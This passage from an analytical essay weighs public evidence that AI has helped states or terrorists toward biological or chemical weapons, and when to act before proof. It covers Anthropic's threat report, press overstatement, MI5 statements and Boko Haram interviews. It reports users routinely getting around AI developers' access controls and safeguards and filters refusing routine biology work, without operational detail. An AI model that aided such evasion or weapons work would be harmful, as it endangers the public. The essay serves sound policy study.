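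These records have almost the opposite weakness to Anthropic's, because the questions were explicit but little is publicly known about who asked them. Some users may have wanted to hurt people, while others may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the model. OpenAI said most of the questions concerned poisons, which a person might ask about with one victim in mind or none. The figure of "hundreds of users" therefore can't be read as a count of people trying to build a weapon.

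OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that the company contacts the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". That test suits a threat to attack a school tomorrow. But someone planning a biological weapon might be months from being able to use it, and so might not meet the test while there was still plenty of time to intervene.

Other developers' public reports mostly cover different dangers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is about hacking, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is about propaganda. The lack of biological cases in these reports is weak evidence that the companies have found none. No US federal law requires companies to report users' questions about biological weapons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot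 provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). A company that publishes its findings can therefore seem more dangerous than one that doesn't publish them or doesn't check.

### What the records leave out

A developer's records are incomplete even for its own models. A reseller can combine many customers in one account, so a single history may mix a virologist's questions with those of unrelated people. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will not keep their conversations, so investigators have little to review later. A user may also take only the harmless parts of a project to one model and the rest to a rival or to an open-weight model on their own computer. The Yemeni group had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

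These gaps make trends hard to interpret. If people learn to send sensitive questions elsewhere, Anthropic will see fewer alarming requests even if dangerous research stays the same or grows. Its records will also include a larger share of careless users than of careful ones, just as the known weapons programs are mostly those that were easier to notice.

Investigators can also misread a user's intentions from the records. Moonshot forwarded some requests to Claude without telling its customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's own model. One customer, whom Anthropic judged likely to be linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance data. An investigator who saw only the conversation might have concluded that this customer had chosen to use an American model.

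Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, argues that specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological products matter more than chatbots. Kaelber is a bioengineer who rejects both the prediction of a civilisation-ending supervirus and the view that AI adds nothing. If he is right, a chatbot company could have perfect records of its users and still miss the AI help that mattered most to a weapons effort.

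### How the caveats fared

Anthropic was explicit about the limits of its evidence. It wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It also did not take the cases as evidence that biological threats assisted by Claude were imminent. It claimed that countries of concern were linked to significant dual-use research and that the people doing it routinely evaded its controls. Some of its wording was less careful, such as the heading of the biology section, "biological misuse", which already sounds like a verdict.

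Two outside experts who read the report before publication described the cases in stronger terms. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of building harmful pathogens. In the same article, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised".

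Weber also said that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop biological weapons. If so, an analyst should start by assuming that weapons work is more likely at a military laboratory in one of those countries than at one elsewhere. But Anthropic had not named any countries, and a high prior probability does not show what particular scientists were doing. Volz's article does not indicate that either expert had seen evidence beyond the report.

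Many headlines left out the uncertainty, including Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026) and Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* even attributed the stronger claim to Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* made the most serious overstatement, saying that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons."

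Smaller changes could mislead readers too:

- McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, wrote for CNN that the sweep had found about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity". Anthropic had called most of them ordinary civilian science.
- The CNN article also quoted Anthropic's line that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Anthropic wrote that about hacking, but the article placed it among the biological cases.
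- Gounder, whose article contains the most useful criticism, described the orthopoxvirus project as an attempt to make the viruses better at dodging immune defences. The grant application proposed to confirm that removing a gene weakens the virus.
- Kaelber summarised all five cases as requests for help "enhancing pathogens or toxins", which doesn't fit the orthopoxvirus project either.

Some of the coverage also exaggerated how well the safeguards had worked. Several headlines said that Anthropic had "blocked" the efforts. The filter blocked the chikungunya grant application and kept the bird flu researcher on weaker models. But Claude wrote the whole orthopoxvirus application and gave extensive help with the venom and toxin research before Anthropic banned the accounts. The headlines could lead readers to believe that the scientists were making weapons and that Anthropic had stopped them,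 but neither belief has good support.

Some reporting was careful. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, quoted Anthropic's statement that the cases were not evidence of imminent threats. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported that the company did not allege an intent to cause harm.

The doubts about these scientists disappeared in public within about a day, while the doubts about Iraq's weapons disappeared over months inside secret agencies. Any reader could compare the headlines with Anthropic's original words, which nobody could do with the files on Curveball. But few people read such a long report, and politicians soon drew on the story. Common Dreams quoted Representative Greg Casar, who wants a ban on superintelligent AI and said the country was relying on companies "to voluntarily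 block weapons of mass destruction". Whether or not his policy is wise, the five cases do not show that anyone had tried to make such a weapon with Claude.

### Anthropic's interests and the lack of outside checks

Anthropic had several reasons to make the threat look serious. Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the report came out two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation and accused AI companies of acting irresponsibly. Evidence of vigilance was useful to the company then. Two days after the report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China. China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).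 Much of the report is about Chinese companies copying Anthropic's models, so the company's security warnings also support its business.

Anthropic also had reasons to play down how much its models helped. If Claude had sped up dangerous research, the company could face lawsuits, regulation and worried investors. Its judgment that Claude gave the bird flu researcher mainly clerical help is plausible, given the models involved, but it is a company's assessment of its own product. Its admission that the filter let most of the toxin work through is more credible because it was embarrassing. None of these interests is a reason to think Anthropic invented the cases.

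Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the scientists' names. They may have done nothing wrong apart from breaking the terms of service, and Anthropic feared that naming them could endanger them. But without the names, outsiders can't look up what the scientists published or who paid for their work, which is the evidence Koblentz asked for. Anthropic shared its findings on the chikungunya platform with government authorities and other AI companies, but its report does not describe any independent review of the conversations.

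Anthropic has allowed more outside scrutiny of how much AI was speeding up its own research, giving METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to internal data. In a letter to a British parliamentary committee in December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, defended the redactions in METR's report but accepted that they made METR's work hard to verify. A similar arrangement for the biological cases would let a reviewer who knew the names check them against publications and funding records, and ask an intelligence agency what it knew about the laboratories. The public would still have to trust the reviewer, but would no longer have to rely on Anthropic's word alone.

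## What have governments and field researchers found in the world?

Governments can investigate people and places that AI developers never see, and researchers can talk to people who have left terrorist groups. Their public findings give good evidence that terrorists use AI for ordinary attacks. The evidence that a state or terrorist group has used AI for biological or chemical weapons is much weaker.

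### American assessments of state programs

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so accusations that a country has broken it usually come from other governments. The State Department's (2025) April compliance report has separate entries on biological issues for China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department said that in 2024 China's military continued biological and toxin research with potential military applications and was using AI in that work. The department also warned that research in Russia, North Korea and Iran raised concerns about their compliance with the treaty. For several years it has judged that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs.

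The department says outright that China's military uses AI, but it says only that the research has "potential" military applications, which is true of most dual-use work on toxins. If the department is right, China's military has access to AI and uses it in biology. That would not show that it has used AI on a weapon, which the third link in the chain requires.

A laboratory's use of AI is also weak evidence about the purpose of its work. Suppose 90% of military laboratories doing offensive toxin research use AI, and 80% of those doing defensive research do too. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, so learning that a laboratory uses AI would raise a 20% probability that its work is offensive to about 22%. The department's public reports also draw on intelligence that outsiders can't examine. To judge whether AI had helped, outsiders would need to know which tools the scientists used and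 what those tools let the scientists do that they couldn't do before.

The Annual Threat Assessment, in which American intelligence agencies describe worldwide threats, is less specific. The director of national intelligence released the latest edition on 18 March 2026, and ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) presents it as reflecting the insights of all the agencies. Defense One (2026) found that it gave AI far more attention than the previous two editions. But it treated AI mainly as an influence on the threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorism, rather than as a separate danger. The 2024 edition had mentioned AI helping to develop new chemical weapons, but only as a hypothetical.

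A hypothetical is not evidence for any link in the chain, and a general statement that AI shapes a threat is little better, since it could refer to propaganda, hacking or drones. Extra attention to AI may only reflect that the technology has become more capable and widely used. Agreement among the agencies doesn't settle the matter either, because their 2002 estimate on Iraq was also a joint judgment, and its claims about mobile laboratories rested mostly on Curveball.

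### MI5's speech of October 2026

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gave his annual speech on 13 October 2026. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. McCallum said his greatest concern about AI misuse was that terrorists might use it to develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens.

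MI5 has seen what the first of these statements describes. The second describes a fear, and McCallum said that the outcome had not yet occurred, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). He also warned that, unless governments put effective guardrails around the technology, fairly unsophisticated attackers "may have a capability uplift", as quoted in CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026). This warning is a conditional forecast about the fourth link, improvement, not a finding that anyone has already gained this ability.

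McCallum was also careful in describing AI's role in ordinary attacks. *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) quotes him as describing terrorists "seeking to exploit AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies". KION reported that in his October 2025 speech he had said would-be attackers "already try to harness AI" for propaganda, scouting targets and "weapons research". Both statements are evidence of use, but "seeking" and "try" leave open whether the AI helped. "Weapons research" could also mean questions about knives, guns or bombs.

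MI5 rarely publishes the intelligence behind such statements, so outsiders usually have to take them on trust until a case reaches court. McCallum's admission that no AI-assisted biological weapon has appeared is the easiest part of his statement to believe, because he was announcing a new AI Threat Assessment Centre and a real biological plot would have been the best argument for it. He might have known of a plot and kept quiet to protect an investigation, but he could have done that without saying that none had happened.

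MI5 may still have missed something, because it works mainly in Britain. A group preparing abroad might escape its notice, as al-Qa'ida's program in Afghanistan largely escaped the CIA's. His "not yet" also describes the final outcome, so it could be true even if a group somewhere had received useful help but was still far from a weapon.

The new centre is a sensible way to bring together agencies and AI specialists, who hold different evidence. It is based at MI5 and draws on the UK's AI Security Institute, so people who know about suspects can talk to people who know what a model can do. In December 2025 the institute reported that leading models had exceeded its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions but still struggled to design a complete plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The institute warned that such results might not carry over to real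 work, and the results were ten months old by the time of McCallum's speech.

Press coverage again mixed what had been observed with what was feared. McCallum said that AI was "supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, but CNN's headline applied the word to "rising threats" in general. Adler listed what terrorists were already trying to do with AI and, in the same sentence, "AI-empowered bioweapons". A reader who saw only that sentence could easily think that MI5 had found both.

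### What former members of Boko Haram described

The most detailed public evidence about terrorists and AI comes from Antonia Juelich's study of Boko Haram, which the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published on 10 July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. The interviewees came from both major factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province and its rival, JAS.

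The former members told her that the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* describes fighters using AI to solve problems in building bombs and fixing faulty weapons. They also used it to plan missions, protect their own security and review what had gone wrong afterwards. Juelich told AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that the groups had dedicated AI units and organised training in how to use chatbots, rather than leaving it to a few curious commanders. The interviews also covered how fighters got around the companies' safeguards.

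Accounts of the study disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of them to 2023 and 2024, while Juelich herself dates them to summer 2025 and early 2026. Her dates are more reliable, and Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) also puts the interviews in 2025 and 2026. The dates affect which models the study covers. Someone who left the group in 2024 and spoke to Juelich a year later could describe only models from 2024 or earlier, which were much weaker than those available in late 2026.

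### What interviews can prove

Interviews are good evidence of how a group organised itself. Members know whether they attended a training course or whether their unit had someone who handled AI, and several people can confirm the same practice. Agreement between the two factions is more informative than agreement within one, because rivals have less opportunity to coordinate their accounts. Juelich held about two interviews per person, and so could also check whether an account changed.

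She had other advantages over the officials who interviewed refugees about yellow rain. Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) quotes her as saying that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and still had to build a lot of trust before people would talk. People who trust an interviewer may be more candid, but they may also want to give her something interesting, or to play down their own part if they fear prosecution. She could interview only people who had left, were within reach and agreed to speak, and they may differ from those who stayed.

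Former members are much less reliable on whether AI made the group more dangerous. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one of them told Juelich. Better advice could plausibly prevent accidents while building bombs. But the fighter was comparing his experience with what he imagined would have happened without AI, and volunteers in laboratory trials have been poor judges of that. Boko Haram had been setting off bombs for more than a decade before ChatGPT appeared, so it already had plenty of expertise. Foreign trainers were also involved and may have improved the group's methods whether or not anyone used a chatbot.

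Investigators could test the claim by measuring each unit's rate of bomb failures and premature explosions before and after it adopted AI, with late adopters as a comparison group. This would be hard to do in northeast Nigeria, and the first units to adopt AI may have been the most competent, but the results would still be better evidence of uplift than opinion.

### No sign of biological or chemical work

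None of the AI-assisted work that Juelich documented involved weapons of mass destruction, according to Peter Bergen. How reassuring that is depends on how many people in a group would have known about such work. If 5% of members would know about a secret poison project, and the 27 people were a random sample who would have mentioned any such project they knew about, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of them knew. If only 0.5% of members would know, the chance falls to about 13%.

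An analyst who began with a 10% suspicion that the group had such a project should therefore lower it to about 3% in the first case, but only to about 9% in the second. A small project is the more likely kind. An ordinary fighter might know as little about a handful of people working with chemicals in another camp as Biopreparat's recruits knew about their own institutes. The silence also counts for more if the interviewer asked directly about poisons. The CIA failed to collect this kind of negative evidence on Iraq.

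The findings about explosives undermine the argument that terrorists are too old-fashioned, or too afraid of surveillance, to use an American company's chatbot. If a group like Boko Haram wanted a biological weapon, it would probably ask AI for help. But the help might not be as useful as it is with explosives. A bomb-maker who follows bad advice usually finds out quickly and can describe the fault and try again, while someone growing a microbe may wait days for a result and not know which of many steps went wrong.

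### Adopters more than pioneers

Daniel Byman, who studies terrorism, and the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian think terrorists adopt technology more than they pioneer it, and expect most groups to take up tools that others have developed and shown to work. Boko Haram fits this description well. Its members used commercial chatbots, and adapted recreational drones for combat, to get better at a kind of war they were already fighting. Byman's introduction to Juelich's December 2026 article describes terrorist groups as "eagerly turning" to AI for far more than propaganda. That is consistent with Byman and Subrahmanian's view, since a group can be eager to use tools that others developed.

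Juelich found adoption "much faster, more extensive and more systematic than we thought". She disagrees mainly with people who expected it to be slow. A group that waits for others to prove a method may adopt it soon afterward.

The view of terrorists as adopters suggests that they are unlikely to be the first to work out how to make a biological weapon with AI. But they might follow if a state, a scientist or an unusual group did so and others could copy the method. There are also exceptions, and even one can do a great deal of harm. Aum Shinrikyo tried anthrax and made sarin when no other terrorist group offered a successful example to copy.

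### When a suspect has used a chatbot

A criminal case about a poison or toxin could fill many of the gaps that interviews and official speeches leave. Police who seize a suspect's phone and search the workroom may find the suspect's questions to an AI system, its answers, records of purchases and the substance itself. A defence lawyer can then challenge the prosecution's account of how this evidence fits together. No other public source is likely to cover a single person's intent, access to AI, use of it, any improvement it brought and the finished product.

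But the suspect's use of a chatbot would prove little by itself. Suppose that every plotter whom AI helps has used a chatbot, and that 70% of the plotters it doesn't help have used one too. If investigators initially put the chance that AI had helped a suspect at 10%, learning that the suspect had used a chatbot would raise it to only about 14%. That second figure will keep falling as chatbots become as common as search engines.

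The transcripts would be much more informative. They would be good evidence that AI improved a suspect's ability if they showed him failing at a step, receiving advice that an ordinary search would not have supplied, and then succeeding by following it. If they contained only questions that an encyclopedia could answer, they would be evidence only of intent and use. Timing also matters, because an answer he received after making a poison can't have helped him make it.

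Investigators also need to confirm what the substance is, as the false ricin finding in London showed. A police statement on the day of an arrest is therefore a poor basis for claiming that a chatbot helped someone make a toxin. A forensic report that both sides have examined is much better.

Known ricin plots give some idea of what people can do without AI. Kamel Bourgass in 2003 and the Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018 acted before chatbots could have helped them. The doctor in Gujarat was arrested in 2025 and so could have used one, but the date is not evidence that he did. Even a complete set of prosecutions would leave out people who were never caught and users whom a company banned without telling the police, as OpenAI did with those who had asked ChatGPT for poison recipes.

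### The public record at each link

| Link | States | Terrorists |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The US judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programs, and has concerns about China and Iran | Strong evidence for a few past groups and plotters, but none from the Boko Haram interviews |
| Access | Strong: Anthropic found state-linked scientists using Claude in countries where it offers no service | Strong: Boko Haram members described using leading chatbots, and investigators have got past safeguards |
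| Use | The US says China's military uses AI in toxin and biological research, but the purpose is uncertain | Good evidence for planning and explosives, and explicit questions about poisons from ChatGPT users of unknown intent |
| Improvement | Scientists probably saved time, but nobody has compared their progress with what they would have done without AI | Former fighters say AI helped with conventional weapons, and tests on volunteers leave moderate help with biology possible |
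| Weapon | State programs predate modern AI, so a weapon would not by itself show that AI had helped | MI5's chief said in October 2026 that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred |

The entries in each column come from different people but are easily mistaken for evidence about one person. The evidence of intent comes from a ricin plotter, the evidence of access from a government tester, the evidence of use from a Nigerian bomb-maker, and the evidence of improvement from a volunteer in a laboratory. Each piece may be sound, but together they don't describe any real attacker. To show that AI has helped someone toward a weapon, the evidence for the first four links has to concern the same person or group.

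Among terrorist groups, Boko Haram comes closest to a proven case of AI help. There is good evidence that it had access to AI and used it, and some testimony about improvement, but this concerns bombs, not biological or chemical weapons. Among states, the closest cases are the scientists in Anthropic's records. They worked in the relevant field and their AI use is recorded in detail, but nobody has shown that they wanted a weapon. The American statement about China's military also leaves intent unproven, and outsiders can see less of the evidence behind it.

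## When is it right to act before the evidence is settled?

Developers and governments have to decide what to do even without a proven case of AI help toward a biological or chemical weapon. Whether a threat is real and whether to act on it are separate questions. A developer can add safeguards without believing its model is dangerous, just as a family can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Keeping the questions separate also helps keep the threat assessment accurate, because people who want action don't have to exaggerate the probability to justify it.

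### A threshold for action

Suppose an official is considering a measure against a possible threat, and p is the probability that the threat is real. If it is real, acting avoids a net loss of L, which is the harm prevented minus the cost of the measure. If it is not, the official has acted on a false alarm, at a cost of C. On average, acting beats doing nothing when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as:

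p > C / (C + L)

If L is 99 times C, the threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. It rises to 50% if the two are equal, and to 80% if a false alarm does four times as much harm as acting on a real threat would prevent. A 5% probability could therefore justify closer monitoring but not a war.

Many measures cost the same whether or not the threat is real. For these, C + L is the harm prevented, so the threshold is the measure's cost divided by that harm. A measure that would prevent $1 billion of damage is worth up to $10 million if the threat has a 1% chance of being real, and up to $500 million if the chance is 50%.

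### The one percent doctrine

Two months after September 11, advisers told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. In the London Review of Books, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron quotes Cheney's reply from a 2006 book by the journalist Ron Suskind. If there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qa'ida get a nuclear weapon, Cheney said, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response." Suskind called this the one percent doctrine.

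Acting on a 1% chance can be sensible. Paulos (2006), in *Cheney's One Percent Doctrine*, points out that doctors routinely vaccinate people whose chance of catching the disease is much less than 1%. The doctrine's mistake is to treat a 1% chance as a certainty. Paulos notes that the chance of rolling a 12 with two dice is almost 3%, so a gambler who followed the doctrine would bet as if a 12 were certain. Similarly, an official who was certain of a threat could reasonably spend up to $1 billion to prevent $1 billion of damage, but a 1% chance justifies spending only up to $10 million.

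Officials can't apply the 1% threshold without an analyst's estimate of the probability, although Cheney also said that the response was "not about our analysis". Washington Monthly (2006) observes that nearly anything has a 1% chance, and that the Bush administration did not treat every such threat as a certainty. In practice, officials could ignore analysis they disliked and choose which threats to act on.

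### Why the Iraq war fails the test

The Iraq war is a harder case for the rule than it looks, because most officials put the chance that Iraq had weapons far above 1%. At a probability of 80%, the rule would favour war if the harm prevented by a justified war were more than a quarter of the harm caused by a mistaken war. The rule gives the wrong answer here because the estimates used in it were wrong.

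One error was to use the probability of the wrong claim. The argument for war depended on Saddam Hussein giving weapons to terrorists who would then use them, not just on his having some. If an official had thought there was an 80% chance that he had weapons, and a 5% chance of such an attack if he did, the probability that mattered would have been 4%. At 4%, war is justified only if the attack it might prevent would do at least 24 times as much harm as the war.

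Peter Bergen, in CTC Sentinel, writes that the invasion of Iraq and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. Twenty-four times that is about 4.9 million lives. This crude calculation leaves out the money spent and any benefit from removing a brutal government. Nobody could have known the toll in advance, but officials could have allowed for a long war. Waldron similarly criticizes the doctrine for taking too little account of the harm the response itself might do.

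The Iraq war was also irreversible, and UN inspectors were still searching the country when the United States decided to invade. The basic rule compares acting now with never acting, but officials can often wait and learn more. Suppose a threat has a 30% chance of being real, a mistaken action does 10 units of harm, and acting on a real threat prevents 30. The threshold for acting is then 25%, and acting now has an average net benefit of 2 units over never acting. If an inspection would settle the matter, with a 10% risk that a real threat strikes before it is finished, the average benefit of waiting is 8.1. If officials could reverse a mistaken action, so that it did only 1 unit of harm in total, the average benefit of acting now would be 8.3. In this example, waiting is much better than an irreversible action but slightly worse than a reversible one.

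Finally, if an action would leave the threat in place, L is zero and the action is not justified, however probable the threat is. Bergen argues that the war brought some of Saddam's former officials together with members of al-Qa'ida to form al-Qa'ida in Iraq. That group set off the chlorine bombs of 2006 and 2007, so the war helped create a crude version of the danger it was meant to prevent.

### AI measures with different costs

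The same rule gives very different thresholds for the measures developers and governments might take. The ratios in this table are invented, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and recalculate the threshold.

| Measure | Main cost of a false alarm | Can it be reversed? | L compared with C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of users | Staff time and some privacy | Yes | 999 times | 0.1% |
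| Blocking some biology requests | Worse help for students, doctors and scientists | Yes | 99 times | 1% |
| Limiting access to vetted researchers | Delays, and exclusion of people without a recognised institution | Yes | 19 times | 5% |
| Withholding a model | Everyone goes without it, including people who never ask about biology | Yes, but not the lost time | 4 times | 20% |
| Sanctions against a state | Hardship for civilians and worse relations | Partly | Equal | 50% |
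| Force against a state | Deaths and a possible wider war | No | One ninth | 90% |

The probabilities in the table also concern different claims. For the first four measures, the claim is that a model could give serious help to someone who would misuse it. For sanctions or force, it is that a particular state has a weapons program that the measure would stop. A test showing that a model helps novices may justify a filter, but it provides almost no evidence about any government's weapons program.

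Anthropic had to choose between two of these measures when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology requests diverted to a weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but thought that waiting for better filters would delay everyone's access by weeks or months. In August it introduced a more precise filter, which diverted about 85% fewer biology requests in Anthropic's tests. The filter still diverts questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't rely on the model.

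Vetting can give those scientists more access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions, and OpenAI admits there that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Vetting reduces this friction for scientists who get in, but it is less effective against insiders such as Bruce Ivins, the sender of the anthrax letters, who would probably have passed.

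### The precautionary decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with safeguards that its policy required only for models above a certain threshold. Like the later CB-1, this threshold concerned significant help to people with basic technical training. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed it. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could therefore no longer rule out that the model could give such help, and its policy allowed it to add the safeguards while it kept testing.

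Anthropic also expected to need these safeguards soon, and wanted to practise using them and find their faults before it depended on them. Filters checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Slower systems reviewed conversations afterwards. Vetted organisations could get exemptions. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them.

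OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classed as having "high" capability for biological risk. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that there was no "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices, and OpenAI later said the same about GPT-5. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and that several improvements since then, though each looked minor, could together take a model across it.

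Both decisions are easy to defend if the safeguards impose little burden and the companies could reverse them. But neither company published a probability or an estimate of the burden, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. "Cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 0.01% or 40%. That vagueness hardly matters for a narrow filter, which even a small probability may justify, but it matters much more when a company blocks almost all biology requests or withholds a model. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) described the danger as low-probability and high-impact, and acknowledged that the company's staff disagreed about its size.

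### "Cannot rule out" and "prove you have no weapons"

Before the 2003 war, the United States demanded that Iraq prove it had no forbidden weapons. An AI developer that adds safeguards because it can't rule out a danger is also asking for evidence that something is absent, and in both cases that evidence can never be complete.

The two standards had very different consequences. Iraq faced invasion if it failed to meet the American demand, while Anthropic only added filters to Opus 4. A model could also meet Anthropic's standard. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, improved less on the tests, and Anthropic did not give it the new filters. Iraq had much less chance of satisfying its accusers, because American officials treated failed searches as a sign that it had hidden its weapons well.

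As models improve, developers may never again be able to show that a leading model is harmless. "Cannot rule out" would then apply to every leading model, and developers would have to justify each safeguard by how likely the danger was and how much the safeguard would reduce it. Governments should also not apply the phrase to other countries. Nobody can rule out that a state with AI models and a biotechnology industry is using the models to misuse the biotechnology, and a suspicion that fits dozens of countries can't justify sanctions against one.

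### What false alarms cost

The most direct harm from acting early is blocked research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 invented tasks that hid a hazard in the attached data. The 16 combinations of model and software refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Most refusals came from the companies' filters, which seemed to react to words such as "pathogen" before the model had examined the data.

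A filter that performed this way with real users would obstruct scientists and do little to stop attackers. But the filters probably do better on everyday requests, because Wintermute and colleagues included many routine tasks that sounded risky and wrote the hazardous ones to avoid suspicious words. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of 52 models, found that a model can refuse more questions in the most dangerous areas without refusing more in the rest of biology. How much a filter obstructs legitimate research therefore depends a great deal on how well the company builds it.

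Filters may also stop the wrong people. Sørensen (2026), in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks*, discusses a Danish government assessment that AI gives untrained people a limited advantage and competent specialists a significant one. She argues that developers concentrate on novices because help to novices is easier to measure. But filters that block skilled attackers would also block many scientists.

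Warnings can also divert attention. Lawson thinks American officials missed September 11 because they imagined too many technological threats, including biological and computer attacks, and didn't know which to concentrate on, not because of the failure of imagination that is commonly blamed. He saw some of this himself while working on a database of chemical and biological terrorism in 1999. But Bergen says that the CIA repeatedly warned the Bush administration about al-Qa'ida in 2001, and that senior officials discounted the warnings because they were preoccupied with states such as Iraq. His account supports the point that officials were distracted, but not the idea that exotic technology was the main distraction.

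The Iraq war, like the yellow rain charge, probably made later warnings harder to believe. Bergen writes that the war damaged America's standing abroad and Americans' faith in their government. If half the people who need to act on a later, true warning ignore it, the warning may prevent only half as much harm. Officials should count that loss among the harms of a false alarm.

A public warning can give an enemy the idea of seeking the weapons it describes. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, bin Laden's deputy, wrote to a colleague about biological and chemical weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center, suggest that he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense. In 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount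 of anthrax could kill half of Washington. Al-Qa'ida began its program in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000.

The memo is good evidence that public warnings influenced Zawahiri, but they were probably not the only cause of al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons. George Tenet traced that interest to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack, and bin Laden had called getting the weapons a religious duty in 1998. Developers can reduce the danger by announcing a safeguard without describing the attack they fear. In 2025 Anthropic withheld details of the scenarios it considered most serious, to avoid encouraging anyone to try them.

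### What waiting for proof costs

The Aum Shinrikyo case shows how much harm delay can do. Police did not press the matter when the cult turned them away from its compound in 1994, months before the subway attack. Japanese law protected religious organisations from state interference, so a mistaken search would have had legal and political consequences, but these would have been much less serious than the harm the cult went on to do.

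Proof may also come too late to be useful. Pita and Gunaratna describe how al-Qa'ida dismissed its first microbiologist in 2000 and gave the work to Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian former army officer with a science degree. He was working in Kandahar when the 2001 invasion forced the group to abandon its laboratory. A government that refused to act without the documents found after the invasion would have waited until the program was over. Waiting would probably have done little harm, because al-Qa'ida does not seem to have had a usable weapon.

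A period without attacks is not always reassuring. According to the Belfer Center, Zawahiri cancelled a planned attack on the New York subway for "something better".

With AI, doing nothing can be irreversible. A company can switch off an unnecessary filter, but it can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The reason for waiting before an invasion, that it can't be undone, therefore also applies to releasing such a model. Safeguards also take time to build, and Anthropic needed several weeks to improve the Fable 5 filter. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) calls for several layers of defence to be in place before AI's ability to help with biological and chemical weapons becomes undeniable.

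### What the disagreement depends on

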